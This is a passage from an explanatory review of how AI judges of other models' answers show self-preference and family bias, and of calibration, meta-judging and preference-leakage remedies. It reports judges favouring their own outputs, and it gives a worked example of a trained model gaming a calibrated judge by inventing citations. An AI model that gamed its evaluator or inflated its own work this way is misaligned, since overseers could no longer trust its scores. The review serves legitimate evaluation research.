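How often this happens depends on the question. In UDA's test, which ranked ten models of varying quality, the group's verdicts agreed with human labels, and many individual quirks could cancel out. But in the *PRIMEAPE* comparison, judges from different developers agreed with one another more than with people, so they share at least some preferences. Those shared preferences matter most when two answers are about equally good, which is also when self-preference can most easily decide the verdict.

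### What a different prompt achieves

Yang and colleagues reduced self-preference by 31.5% on average without training, by changing only the prompt. They had the judge choose between the two answers on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, one at a time, rather than asking which was better overall. The answer that won on at least three of the five became the verdict. They reasoned that a familiar style would have less chance to influence the whole judgment if the judge had to decide specific questions, such as which answer is more accurate.

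The researchers tried this on four of the models with a strong bias towards themselves, and the bias fell by 31.5% on average. For LongCat-Flash-Chat it fell by 69.9%, from 0.307 to about 0.09. The reductions for the other three, DeepSeek-V3.2 and two Gemma 3 models, must therefore have averaged only about 10% or 19%, depending on how the researchers calculated the overall average. Asking the judges to explain their reasoning before the verdict did not work as well, and sometimes increased the bias.

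This test separates quality from partiality better than the tests of DPO and Genii because it uses the equal-quality pairs described earlier, although it relies on two other models to identify those pairs. A new prompt also leaves the model unchanged, so the judge's "own answers" are still the ones it would write. Yang and colleagues report that the judges were still about as good as before at spotting clearly better answers.

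The percentages for the prompt, DPO and Genii can't be ranked because they measure different things on different models. But the kind of prompt clearly matters. The warning in Barzdukas and colleagues' experiment changed none of the illegitimate verdicts. When Liu and colleagues asked judges to review their verdicts and correct any bias, the rate at which Llama 3.1 8B chose its own wrong answers rose from 4.7% to 38.9%. Both teams compared their training with prompts that did little or made self-preference worse. Comparing training with the five separate questions, on the same pairs of answers, would be a stricter test of whether training is worth the effort.

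## What does calibration against human labels correct?

Calibration uses human labels for a sample of answers to correct the judge's results on the rest. It leaves the judge as it is, whereas the methods described so far change the judge or its prompt, or combine the verdicts of several judges.

Calibration can give exactly the right overall rate of correct answers and still leave every wrong verdict in place, so how well it works depends on what the verdicts are for. A company choosing between two chatbots can use the corrected rates, because it needs to know how often each one is right, not which answers the judge got wrong. Calibration helps less when a training algorithm relies on the judge to pick the better of two particular answers, since those individual verdicts can still be wrong.

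### Correcting an average

Suppose a judge marks each answer right or wrong. Its sensitivity, q₁, is the share of right answers that it passes, and its specificity, q₀, is the share of wrong answers that it fails. If a model is right at a true rate θ, the judge passes a share

p = θq₁ + (1 − θ)(1 − q₀)

of its answers. The first term covers right answers and the second covers wrong ones that slip through. Solving for θ gives

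true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this formula in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to LLM judges, using human labels to estimate the two error rates. In one of the paper's examples, a judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7 overrates any model that is right less than 75% of the time, because such a model gives many wrong answers that the judge can mark as correct. The judge underrates any model that is right more often than that, so subtracting the same number of points from every model's score would not correct the errors.

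If a judge favours its own answers, its error rates depend on which model wrote the answer. Suppose two models are each right 60% of the time, and one of them is also the judge. The judge's sensitivity is 0.9 for both models' answers, but its specificity is 0.7 for its own answers and 0.9 for the other model's.

| | Judge's own model | Other model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| True rate | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0 |
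| Rate the judge reports | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.08 |
| Corrected with the pooled specificity of 0.8 | 0.657 | 0.543 | 0.114 |
| Corrected with each model's own specificity | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0 |

The pooled correction makes the false gap wider. It uses the same error rates for both models, so the specificity terms in the numerators cancel when one corrected score is subtracted from the other, and the corrected gap is the reported gap divided by (sensitivity + specificity − 1), here 0.7. This divisor is between zero and one for any imperfect judge that is better than chance, so the correction always widens the gap. That is right if the judge treats both models alike, because its mistakes then make real differences look smaller than they are, but the correction widens a gap caused by favouritism by the same factor.

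Lee and colleagues assume in their main analysis that the judge's errors depend only on whether an answer is right, but a judge with self-preference breaks that assumption. They suggest estimating error rates separately for groups such as short and long answers, and an evaluator could do the same for each author's answers.

### What a shared correction did to a real comparison

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) tested both kinds of correction on Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. The questions came from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test whose answer key took the place of human labels. The shared correction measured the judge's error rates on Qwen's answers and applied them to both models. This reproduces the situation of a developer who already has labels for its current model and doesn't want to pay for more to evaluate a new one.

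The table shows Gemma's lead over Qwen in percentage points, with Mistral Large as the judge. Brackets give 95% intervals. The last column uses a method explained below.

| Subject | True lead | Reported by the judge | Shared correction | Separate corrections | PPI++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 4.8 | −12.7 | −33.0 (−49 to −19) | −0.2 (−64 to 53) | 14.9 (6 to 24) |
| Mathematics | 0.3 | −4.6 | −8.9 (−16 to −3) | −3.7 (−18 to 8) | −0.9 (−8 to 6) |

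Gemma was better than Qwen at biology, but the judge scored it well below Qwen, and applying the same correction to both models more than doubled the gap. The judge had passed 98.8% of Qwen's right answers but only 74.6% of Gemma's. Correcting each model separately no longer put Qwen clearly ahead, but the resulting interval was too wide to be useful. It was so wide because the formula divides by the judge's sensitivity plus its specificity minus one, which was close to zero for Gemma's answers.

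Favouritism can't fully explain these results. A second judge, Gemma 4 31B, is from the same family as Gemma 3, yet it also passed only 74.6% of Gemma 3's right answers, against 97.5% of Qwen's. Both judges read the model's reasoning with the final answer removed, so they may have rejected right answers that were badly argued. A judge's error rates can evidently differ between models for reasons unrelated to family, and a correction shared across models fails in those cases too.

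In mathematics, the judge's overall quality did not differ significantly between the two models, yet the shared correction turned a near tie into a clear defeat for Gemma. Finding no significant difference in a small sample therefore isn't enough to justify using the same correction for both models.

### Prediction-powered inference

Another method skips sensitivity and specificity. In prediction-powered inference, which *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) sets out for LLM judges, the evaluator measures how far the judge's average is from the human one on the labelled answers, then subtracts that difference from the judge's average on the full set:

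estimate = judge's average − average of (judge's verdict − human label).

For example, a judge passes 66% of 10,000 answers. People label another 200 answers. The judge passes 67% of these and people pass 61%, so the judge's pass rate is 6 points too high and the corrected estimate for the 10,000 is 60%. This estimate is right on average however few labels there are, as long as the labelled answers are a random sample of the same kind of answers. Each model needs its own labels if the judge may treat the models differently.

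PPI++ starts from the human average and adds only as much of the judge's information as is useful. With a poor judge, it falls back on the human labels instead of dividing by a number near zero. In Fiedler's biology test, PPI++ was the only method that correctly put Gemma ahead. It still exaggerated the lead, and its confidence interval missed the true value, possibly because the labelled questions happened to suit Gemma.

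The published variance formulas allow a rough comparison of these methods. Take the judge's own model from the earlier example, with 200 human labels and an unlimited supply of verdicts:

| Method | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|
| Human labels alone | ±6.8 points |
| Sensitivity and specificity | ±8.6 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | ±5.8 points |
| PPI++ | ±5.3 points |

An unlimited number of verdicts narrows the margin by about a point, and the sensitivity and specificity formula does worse than ignoring the judge. Lee and colleagues found the same on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare anonymous chatbots. None of the seven judges was accurate enough for the formula to beat a plain average of the same human labels, though Claude Opus 4.6 came close. On AlpacaEval, GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough.

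Comparing two models is even harder. With 200 separate labels for each model, prediction-powered inference would estimate the gap in the example with a margin of error of ±7.3 points, almost as large as the false gap of 8 points. Narrowing the margin to ±4 points would take about 660 labels per model.

The older formula's one advantage over prediction-powered inference, as Lee and colleagues show, is that it stays valid when the share of right answers changes after the labelling, provided that the judge's error rates don't change. Prediction-powered inference or PPI++ is therefore the better choice with fresh, randomly chosen labels, while the older formula is better suited to old labels for a model whose accuracy has since changed.

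### Estimating the bonus

Many judges give scores instead of passing or failing an answer. For these, Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, estimate self-preference with a regression, which finds the numbers that best fit an equation to the data. In simplified form, the equation is

judge's score = α + β × human score + γ (if the judge wrote the answer) + λ (if a relative wrote it).

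The full version also gives each judge and each scoring criterion its own starting level. The slope β measures how closely the judge's scores follow human scores. These terms keep the method from counting a judge as biased just because it is strict or uses only part of the scale. The bonus γ is the extra score a judge gives its own answer over another that people consider equally good, and λ is the equivalent bonus for answers from its model family.

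In one of the paper's simulations, β is 0.8 and γ is 0.25. If people score two answers at 0.5, the judge gives another model's answer 0.40 and its own 0.65. Now suppose people score the judge's answers 0.3 lower than the other model's on average. Without the bonus γ, the judge would score its own answers 0.24 lower. With it, the two models get nearly equal scores, and the favouritism is visible only by comparison with the human scores.

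For the real data, nine models answered 596 prompts, and three trained annotators scored each of the 5,364 answers on up to six criteria, such as completeness and faithfulness. The same nine models then acted as judges. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave their own answers a bonus, and both the GPT and Claude judges favoured answers from other models in their families. Llama 3 8B marked its own answers down, mainly on faithfulness. The effects were small, around 0.02, with most average scores between 0.90 and 1. However, the difference between GPT-4o's and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores was about as small, so a bonus of this size could decide which of them ranked higher.

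Spiliopoulou and colleagues' estimates of the bonus hardly changed when they controlled for answer length, and stayed similar when they replaced the human scores with scores from judges in unrelated model families. To correct a judge, they propose subtracting the estimated bonus from its scores. When few human labels are available, they recommend using prediction-powered inference separately for each criterion, and separately for models in the judge's family and for other models.

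Noisy human scores can make this regression show self-preference where there is none. All three annotators agreed on 81% of the scores, but agreement beyond chance was low (0.28, where 1 is perfect), partly because nearly all the scores were high. Such noise flattens the estimated slope. Suppose the true slope is 0.8, noise reduces the estimate to 0.4, and the judge's own answers really are better by 0.1. The judge should then score them 0.08 higher, but the regression attributes only 0.04 of that to quality and the other 0.04, twice the size of the effects in the study, to self-preference.

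The regression also includes differences in taste in γ if a judge likes a certain style more than people do and writes in that style itself. An evaluator correcting a leaderboard may want this, since the extra credit is undeserved whatever its cause. But an evaluator can't tell from γ why the judge favours its own work.

### Right rates, wrong order

Subtracting γ lowers the score of every answer the judge wrote by the same amount. Suppose GPT-4 scores its answers with disclaimers two points too high and its plain answers correctly, and half its answers have disclaimers. The average bonus is one point. Subtracting it corrects GPT-4's average score, but leaves each answer with a disclaimer one point too high and makes each plain answer one point too low. The order of GPT-4's own answers also stays the same, even where it ranked an answer with a disclaimer above a better plain one.

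The same happens when the judge states how confident it is. Suppose the judge is 80% sure that its own answer is better in each of ten comparisons, and people prefer its answer in six of them. Calibration lowers all ten confidences to 60%. The average is now correct, but 60% is still above half, so the judge picks its own answer all ten times and makes the same four mistakes. If people had preferred its answer in only four comparisons, calibration would lower the confidences to 40% and reverse all ten verdicts, which would correct six and make four correct ones wrong. A correction based only on who wrote each answer has to treat all ten comparisons alike. An evaluator who wants the win rate should therefore average the calibrated confidences, which gives 60% in the first example, instead of counting verdicts, which gives 100%.

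Such a correction may have no effect on training. An equal deduction from all of one actor's scores cancels out, just as the judge's bonus for its own answers does, both in the self-rewarding loop's preference pairs and in GRPO's comparison with the group average. A developer could therefore calibrate a judge's scores for each author and publish an accurate leaderboard, but still train the same model as before.

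### Calibrating within many groups at once

A correction can change the order of answers by the same author only if it uses something about them other than who wrote them. *A CallM Judge Is a Better Judge* (2026) introduces CallM, which uses the answers' content. CallM corrects a judge that compares two answers and outputs its confidence that a person would prefer the first. It is based on multicalibration, which requires the confidences to match human choices within many groups of comparisons at once.

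On this view, family bias is a fault in calibration within a particular group, such as the comparisons where only the first answer comes from the judge's family. Let Y be 1 if the person prefers the first answer and 0 otherwise, and let f be the judge's confidence. The comparisons in group g fall into bands I by confidence, for instance 70% to 80%. The bias for the group is the largest average error in any band:

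bias(g) = max over I of | E[ Y − f | group g, f in I ] |.

Suppose that in the 70% to 80% band the judge is 75% confident on average, but people prefer the first answer 60% of the time. In the 20% to 30% band, it is 25% confident on average, but people prefer the first answer 35% of the time. The judge's confidence is 15 points too high in the first band and 10 points too low in the second, so the group's bias is 15 points. If both bands had the same number of cases, the average error would be only 2.5 points, because the two errors mostly cancel.

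CallM works like this:

1. The judge compares two answers and states its confidence.
2. A language model turns each answer into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its content and style. CallM takes the difference between the two vectors and compresses it.
3. An algorithm called MCGrad uses human labels to find combinations of vector values and confidence levels where the judge is too sure or not sure enough. It builds a correction from decision trees.
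4. For a new comparison, the correction adjusts the confidence. If the result crosses 50%, the verdict changes.

Nobody has to tell the algorithm who wrote the answers. The main theorem limits how much bias can remain in a group, even one that nobody has listed. The limit is the sum of three terms:

- the calibration error that the algorithm leaves behind;
- what the vectors miss about the judge's errors, multiplied by what they miss about which comparisons belong to the group;
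- the error in reconstructing the group from the vectors, multiplied by any systematic error that the vectors still show.

Because of the products, the vectors don't have to identify the group if they capture the judge's errors well. On one dataset, guessing the groups used to measure position bias from the vectors was no better than chance, with only half the guesses right. The error for position still fell from 12.3% to 2.8%.

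If the vectors miss both things, the bias remains. For example, a judge might always be 50% confident that people will prefer the first answer, when they actually prefer it in 60% of the comparisons in a group that makes up half of all comparisons, and in 40% of the rest. The judge looks perfectly calibrated overall. If the vectors contain no information about which comparisons are in the group, the algorithm can't find the 10-point error there.

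The developer can solve this by adding an input that shows whether each comparison belongs to the group, for instance whether only the first answer comes from the judge's family. With group membership included in the inputs, both products become zero and only the algorithm's leftover error remains. This requires a record of who wrote each answer, which a developer running its own evaluation usually has.

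According to a second theorem, accuracy rises whenever the gains from reversing verdicts outweigh the remaining calibration error. For example, if CallM reverses a verdict with 60% confidence in the new one, and that confidence is well calibrated, the new verdict is right 60% of the time, compared with 40% for the old one.

### How much family bias did CallM remove?

The main experiment used Muse-Glimmer-30B, a model from Meta, as the judge, and counted answers from Meta's Llama models as its family. It therefore tested family bias across two lines of models from one developer, not self-preference. Family labels were missing from one of the five datasets, PKU, which covers safety-related prompts. For the other four, the table shows the calibration error in the worst family group:

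| Dataset | Comparisons | Raw judge | CallM | CallM with groups named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 53,800 | 16.1% | 2.6% | 2.5% |
| PPE | 10,200 | 15.0% | 4.8% | 4.6% |
| RewardBench | 3,000 | 6.8% | 5.2% | 4.6% |
| MT-Bench | 709 | 12.0% | 11.9% | 11.6% |

The median reduction is about 46%, ranging from 84% on Chatbot Arena to 1% on MT-Bench. The number of labels probably explains much of this variation. CallM learned from four fifths of each dataset, about 43,000 labelled comparisons for Chatbot Arena and fewer than 600 for MT-Bench. Naming the groups added little for family bias, since the family groups could already be identified from the vectors with about 98% accuracy. It helped more with the preference for long answers, where it cut the remaining error by 32% on average.

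It is less clear that the error came from family bias. The raw judge's errors for family and position are identical on both Chatbot Arena (16.11%) and PPE (15.01%), which suggests that both reflect a general fault in its confidence, unrelated to who wrote the answers. On RewardBench and MT-Bench, its family error did not reach the paper's threshold for strong evidence of miscalibration. However, CallM beat two simple corrections that ignore groups, on every dataset and for every bias, so it removed more than general overconfidence. It is hard to say how much of the rest was favouritism towards Llama.

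Accuracy rose by an average of 4.6 points across the five datasets. On Chatbot Arena, it rose from 63% to 68%, while the simple corrections reached 65%. The gain may not come only from removing biases. An algorithm given the content of the answers and 43,000 human choices can also learn what people like, including things the judge did not take into account.

### What human labels can't supply

Rare groups are the most practical problem. The theorem's limit becomes looser as a group gets rarer, because the same total error is spread over fewer cases. Measuring the human preference rate in one confidence band to within 5 points takes up to about 400 labels, so ten bands take about 4,000. If only one comparison in 20 belongs to the group, a developer labelling at random would need to label 80,000 comparisons. Selecting comparisons from the group would take far fewer labels. A newly released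 model has no labelled answers, so its first evaluation must use a correction from other models, which carries the risk that Fiedler's biology test showed.

Human labels also contain errors, and the most harmful are those whose frequency depends on which model wrote the answer. Suppose two models are each right 60% of the time, and human labellers accept every right answer. They also accept 20% of the first model's wrong answers, because it writes persuasively, but only 5% of the second's. The models would then score 68% and 62% on the human labels. A judge perfectly calibrated to those labels would reproduce this false six-point gap, even if it rated the two models equally before calibration. Collecting more labels with the same bias would only make the evaluator more certain of the wrong result.

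Sometimes the human verdict is what matters. A user asked which list of blue items they prefer can't be wrong in the way someone checking a proof can. But people differ, and an average of their preferences may not suit any one of them. Lee and colleagues assume that annotators agree or settle their differences by a fixed rule, but note that for subjective tasks the target may have to be the whole range of human opinion and how common each view is.

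Calibration can make a good judge worse on tasks that people can't judge well. Suppose that annotators can't follow two long proofs and pick one at random. Their choices then match any verdict half the time, and calibration pulls the judge's confidence towards 50%, even if the judge was right. Expert graders avoid this problem where they are available. But as models take on work that few experts can check, labels become scarcer and less reliable for the same answers where it is hard to tell whether the judge is partial.

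### When an actor trains against the corrected judge

A judge is calibrated on the answers that people labelled, so its scores may stop being accurate when training changes the answers. For example, if a calibrated judge gives each of 100 answers a 90% chance of being acceptable, people accept 90 of them. Say five of the ten rejected answers contain an invented citation that the judge doesn't detect. An actor trained on these scores may learn that inventing a citation is an easy way to get a 90% score. If half the answers scored at 90% contain an invented citation after training, people accept only about 47 in 100, even though the judge still scores them at 90%.

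The judge hasn't changed, and its calibration was correct when the developer measured it. But its specificity has fallen sharply because most wrong answers are now of a kind it can't detect. Lee and colleagues' formula allows for a change in how many answers are wrong, but only if the judge still catches them at the same rate. Fiedler warns that checks on the original labelled sample would not reveal such a change.

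Naming the group doesn't help either, since the actor and the judge may be as closely related as before. The developer has to label new answers from the trained actor, especially the highest-scoring ones, and fit the correction again. If training then continues, the actor's answers can develop another flaw that the judge doesn't detect, and the new labels go out of date as well.

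## When does another level of checking remove the bias, and when does it only move it?

New human labels for every round of training are expensive, so a developer may prefer to have another model check the judge. There is a simple argument that this can't remove the bias:

1. The meta-judge is a language model, so it has tastes of its own.
2. Training rewards the judge for judgments that the meta-judge likes.
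3. The judge therefore learns the meta-judge's tastes.
4. Whatever bias the meta-judge has, the judge ends up with it too, so the extra level has only moved the problem.

If another model checks the meta-judge, the same argument applies to that model. But the argument may not fully hold, because the meta-judge's preferences may be better than the judge's, and the judge may learn them only in part.

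### A toy model

The following model is an illustration with invented numbers, not a description of a real system. A judge gives an answer of quality q a score of q + b if it wrote the answer, and q if it didn't. The meta-judge has its own estimate of the judge's answers, q + m, and rewards the judge for coming close to it. On the judge's own answers, the reward is

−(b − m)².

Quality drops out because both models estimate it correctly, so training can change only the bonus. If each round moves b a fraction η of the way towards m, then after t rounds the bonus is

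m + (1 − η)ᵗ × (b₀ − m),

where b₀ is its starting value. The table starts with a bonus of 2 and sets η to one half.

| Meta-judge | Judge's bonus for itself after 1 round | After 3 rounds | Eventually | Judge's bonus for another model, eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shares the judge's bias (m = 2) | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Has no bias (m = 0) | 1 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| Favours another model by 2 (m = 0) | 1 | 0.25 | 0 | 2 |

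When m equals b, the judge already earns the highest possible reward, so training changes nothing. When m is zero, the bias halves with every round. If m is larger than b, the extra level makes the judge worse. This may have happened in Meta-Rewarding as its meta-judge came to prefer high scores.

A meta-judge that favours a model other than the judge, perhaps the meta-judge itself, is the hardest kind to detect. The judge's self-preference disappears as fast as it would with an unbiased meta-judge, so a developer who measures only self-preference can't tell which kind of meta-judge they have. After one round, the judge gives a bonus of 1 both to itself and to the favoured model. A comparison between those two would look fair, although both have an undeserved advantage over every other model.

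Adding levels doesn't change this. If another model trains the meta-judge, m moves towards that model's bonus, and b follows m. Eventually only the top level's bias affects b, so ten levels with the same bias reduce b no more than one does.

### Why verdicts alone can't reveal the bias

Suppose the judge gives its own answer an 8 and another model's answer a 6. Its own answer may be two points better, or the answers may be equally good and the judge may have added two points to its own. A meta-judge that sees only the scores can't tell which, no matter how many scores it sees.

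Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, prove this for judges that compare answers in pairs. In their model, the probability that the judge prefers answer 1, shown first, to answer 2 is

σ(θ₁ − θ₂ + c(x₁ − x₂) + κ).

Here θ is an answer's quality, x marks a feature such as extra elaboration, c is the judge's liking for that feature, and κ is its preference for the first position. If the quality of every answer with the feature rises by δ and c falls by δ, the two changes cancel and every probability stays the same, so no set of comparisons can separate quality from bias. Xu and colleagues confirmed this on 48 sets of verdicts from four real judges. Even the largest sets, with 26 times as many comparisons as the smallest, contained no information about c. The researchers also note that x could mark answers from the judge's own model family, in which case c corresponds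 to b in the toy model.

A common workaround is to assume that answers with the feature are no better on average than answers without it. This works when the assumption is true. On a set of machine-written summaries where people preferred the longer ones, the method found 52% of the best summaries without correcting for length and 43% with the correction. For authorship, the assumption would fail worst with strong judges, because the correction would treat their own answers' deserved wins as favouritism.

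The missing information has to come from somewhere else, such as a small set of trusted labels. Xu and colleagues apply a correction only if the corrected ranking agrees with those labels at least as well as the uncorrected one does. With ten or more labels, this rule never wrongly applied the correction in 6,000 trials. It was also cautious. Even with 40 labels, it applied the correction in only 59% of the sets where the feature had nothing to do with quality.

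The other source is the same content in two versions, one terse and one elaborate. The versions are equal in quality by design, so any difference in the verdicts comes from the judge's taste or the order in which it saw them. Chae and colleagues tested authorship in much the same way by showing judges one story selection under two labels. Testing authorship without labels is harder, because two models would have to write the same content equally well.

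### Is checking easier than judging?

A meta-judge that reads the answers can add information that isn't in the scores. Its job may also be easier than the judge's if, as DeepSeekMath-V2 assumes, confirming a reported error is easier than finding one. When the error is obvious, the meta-judge's taste has little influence, and m should be small.

To support this reply, researchers would have to show that a model catches bad judgments more reliably than it avoids writing them. They would have to show this specifically for judgments that favour the model's own wrong answers, because a meta-judge could be better on average without being better at catching those. The reply also doesn't cover every task. When GPT-4 approves of its own disclaimer about the blue items, there is no error to confirm, and deciding whether the disclaimer is welcome is as hard for a meta-judge as for a judge.

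### Does the meta-judge ask a different question?

A judge picks the better answer, and a meta-judge checks whether that judgment is sound. The prompt in *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* tells the meta-judge to consider whether a judgment follows the rubric, assesses the answer accurately, and applies the criteria consistently. A model can largely check consistency by comparing the judgment with the rubric. But to check accuracy, it has to assess the answer itself, which brings its own preferences back in.

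A judgment can therefore be consistent but still partial. In the earlier example of the blue items, the judgment that rewarded the disclaimer for sounding like an AI assistant followed the rubric perfectly. Testing this reply requires comparing how often a meta-judge approves wrong judgments that favour its own answers with how often it approves equally wrong judgments that favour other models' answers. If the rates match, changing the question keeps the meta-judge's self-preference out.

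Silva and colleagues conclude their January 2026 survey by arguing that several layers of language models judging one another have limited value, because the models have similar biases and meta-judging "mostly checks internal consistency rather than truth". They consider human judgment essential, especially for tasks that are subtle or involve values. Their conclusion is an informed opinion rather than a measured result, and elsewhere in the survey they call meta-judging promising and recommend it as a complement to careful evaluation.

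In *Meta-Rewarding Language Models*, Wu and colleagues are more hopeful. They see self-improvement without human feedback as a promising route to "super alignment", or aligning models whose work people can no longer judge. Human labels can't be better than the people who supply them, so a model that improves its own judging might go further. Wu and colleagues cite the actor's rising win rate as evidence.

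The two views are partly compatible. A meta-judge that removes careless judgments gives the actor better training pairs, even if it leaves in place a preference that both levels share. But Wu and colleagues also report that the judge improved little on answers it had not written, and it must assess those well to be fair to other authors. If models did surpass human judgment, checking the top level for bias would also become much harder.

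### Do models make different mistakes?

A meta-judge can also help if it is no more accurate than the judge, as long as it makes different mistakes. Suppose 20 of a judge's 100 verdicts are wrong, and a meta-judge misjudges one verdict in five. If its mistakes are independent of the judge's, it will approve four of the 20 wrong verdicts, but it will also reject 16 of the 80 right ones. If the two models tend to make the same mistakes, it might approve 12 or 15 of the 20 wrong verdicts.

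*Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (2026) presents a method that combines several imperfect annotators and corrects their errors without gold labels. The method requires the errors to be independent once the analysis accounts for the true label and known features of the task, such as its difficulty. Where independence is hard to believe, the paper recommends collecting gold labels instead.

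It is often hard to believe that different language models make independent errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* examines multiple-choice questions that two models both got wrong. On one leaderboard, with 71 models, pairs chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random choice. On another, with 349 models, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choice. Some of this agreement may come from wrong options that are nearly right, which any competent model would be more likely to choose.

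Choosing a meta-judge from a different company helps less than one might expect. On the smaller leaderboard, sharing a developer raised agreement on wrong answers by about 2 points, while agreement rose by about 13 points if both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average. On the larger leaderboard, a shared developer raised agreement by about 7 points and accuracy raised it by about 5. Models from different companies can also be related. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer 99.9% of the time when both were wrong, although the researchers knew of no public link between them.

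Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, tested whether such similarity affects judging. Two accurate models will agree often just because both are right, so their measure subtracts the agreement one would expect from independent models of the same accuracy:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

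For example, two independent models that are each right on 80% of four-option questions would agree on about 65% of them. If two models with that accuracy agree on 75%, their similarity is about 0.28. The full measure also uses the probability each model gives to every option.

Nine judges then marked free-text answers from 39 models without an answer key. All nine gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after the researchers allowed for those models' accuracy (the remaining correlations ranged from 0.35 to 0.65). For instance, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers correct and 67% of Llama 3.1 70B's, although Llama was more accurate on the multiple-choice version (51% against 41%). A judge's favouritism can therefore extend to similar models outside its own family.

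The same study also contains good evidence that it helps when models make different errors. Goel and colleagues fine-tuned larger models on labels written by smaller ones, using 12 pairs of models and 15 language tasks. The smaller models, already trained on the tasks, had an average accuracy of 79.2%. The larger models' average rose from 75.1% to 82.5%, overtaking the smaller models. The gains were larger where the two models initially made different mistakes.

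When the teacher got a question wrong but a copy of the student trained on true labels got it right, the student was right 71.9% of the time. This counts against the claim that a trained judge simply copies its meta-judge's faults. But the result may not carry over to self-preference, because a consistent preference for one style is easier to imitate than scattered factual mistakes.

Goel and colleagues also compared 130 models and found that mistakes become more alike as models improve, even when the models come from different developers. They warn that people may come to rely more on AI checkers just as those checkers become less independent. Both studies used models from 2025 or earlier. They show correlations on multiple-choice questions, so they provide little evidence about shared tastes in open-ended writing.

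### How a taste passes from one model to another

Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, studied tastes more directly. Many developers train a model (the student) on answers written by a stronger model (the generator), then evaluate it with a judge. If the generator and the judge are related, the judge may overrate the student because it writes in a style that the judge likes. Li and colleagues distinguish three ways in which the two can be related:

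- **Same model:** the generator is also the judge.
- **Inheritance:** one was fine-tuned from the other, or trained on its outputs.
- **Same family:** both belong to one line of models, such as different versions of GPT.

In the main experiment, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answered 30,000 prompts. The researchers fine-tuned separate copies of Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 14B on each set of answers. They then matched the copies against each other on two benchmarks and had the three models that wrote the answers judge the results.

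A student's leakage score is the percentage by which its win rate with its own generator as judge exceeds the average of its win rates with its own and the rival generator as judges. The score for the pair is the mean over both students. If each student wins 60% of the time with its own generator as judge and 40% with the rival, the score is 20%.

| Generators and judges | Mistral students | Qwen students |
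|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama and Gemini | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and Llama | −0.1% | 1.7% |

The scores near zero for GPT-4o and Llama don't prove that these judges were fair. The measure detects only disagreement between two judges, so two judges with the same preferences would also score zero.

The researchers then varied the relation between generator and judge, using the Mistral students and the pairing of GPT-4o with Gemini:

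| Relation between generator and judge | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Inheritance, same prompts | 19.3% |
| Inheritance, different prompts | 22.3% |
| Same family, closely related versions | 8.9% |
| Same family, older versions as judges | 2.8% |

The inheritance result matters most when each model is trained on the output of the one before it. In this experiment, a Mistral student trained on the judge's answers wrote the training data for a second Mistral student. The judge's preferences were almost as strong in the second student as in the first. Using an intermediate model therefore doesn't make the training data independent of the judge.

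The judges didn't seem to recognise their students' answers. When asked to pick their own student's answer from two, they were right between 30% and 52% of the time, no better than guessing. Yet a small classifier could tell the three students' answers apart with 82.4% accuracy, so the answers did contain identifying traces. Some of these traces were stylistic. When another model rewrote the answers to remove stylistic habits, leakage fell from 17.5% to 9.0% between GPT and Gemini, and from 18.8% to 14.6% between Llama and Gemini.

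Li and colleagues also tried to correct the bias, using pairs of answers that people had judged. GPT-4 was the judge, and one answer in each pair came from a model trained on GPT outputs. They measured how much more often GPT-4 wrongly chose that answer than wrongly rejected it. The difference was 17.8 points at first, 18.3 with a changed prompt and 18.7 after paraphrasing. The most effective remedy was to adjust the scores using additional, held-out data, which lowered the difference to 7.3.

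### Judges that learn from another model's verdicts

Developers often train judges on a stronger model's judgments because these are cheap. *JudgeLM* (2023) supplied 100,000 judgments written by GPT-4, which cost about $4,000. As the toy model shows, a Llama judge trained on GPT-4's verdicts might stop favouring Llama's answers and start favouring GPT-4's. It would then pass a test for self-preference despite its new bias.

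The closest experiment in *Preference Leakage* used DPO. The students wrote their own answers, and the generator chose between them. The leakage score was 5.2%, compared with 23.6% when students copied the generator's answers. Students seem to pick up less of a generator's taste from its verdicts than from its prose. But these students were learning to write, whereas a judge trained on verdicts learns to imitate the biased choices themselves. We therefore can't infer much from this score about how much bias such a judge would pick up. To measure that, researchers could apply Roytburg and colleagues' control to the teacher's wrong answers before and after training the judge.

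The reference scores used to test a judge can inherit a bias in the same way. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) tests judges on 54 folders of code. Human experts scored 15 of them, and a model calibrated against those experts scored the other 39. The paper acknowledges that agreement with the "correct" scores is therefore mostly agreement with a model. All the agents and judges in the study also came from one model family, so a preference shared by the family would not have shown up as an error.

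### How many human labels can a model replace?

If human labels are the safest source of outside information, the next question is how far a second model can reduce the number that an evaluator needs. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, give a strict answer for estimating how often a model is right. They assume a random sample of human labels, a large supply of judge's verdicts, and a method that is correct on average, such as prediction-powered inference. Even the best such method still needs at least a share

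1 − ρ²

of the labels that it would need without the judge, where ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the true ones. If the judge agrees with the truth no more often than the evaluated model is right, ρ² can't exceed one half. The judge can then save at most half the labels.

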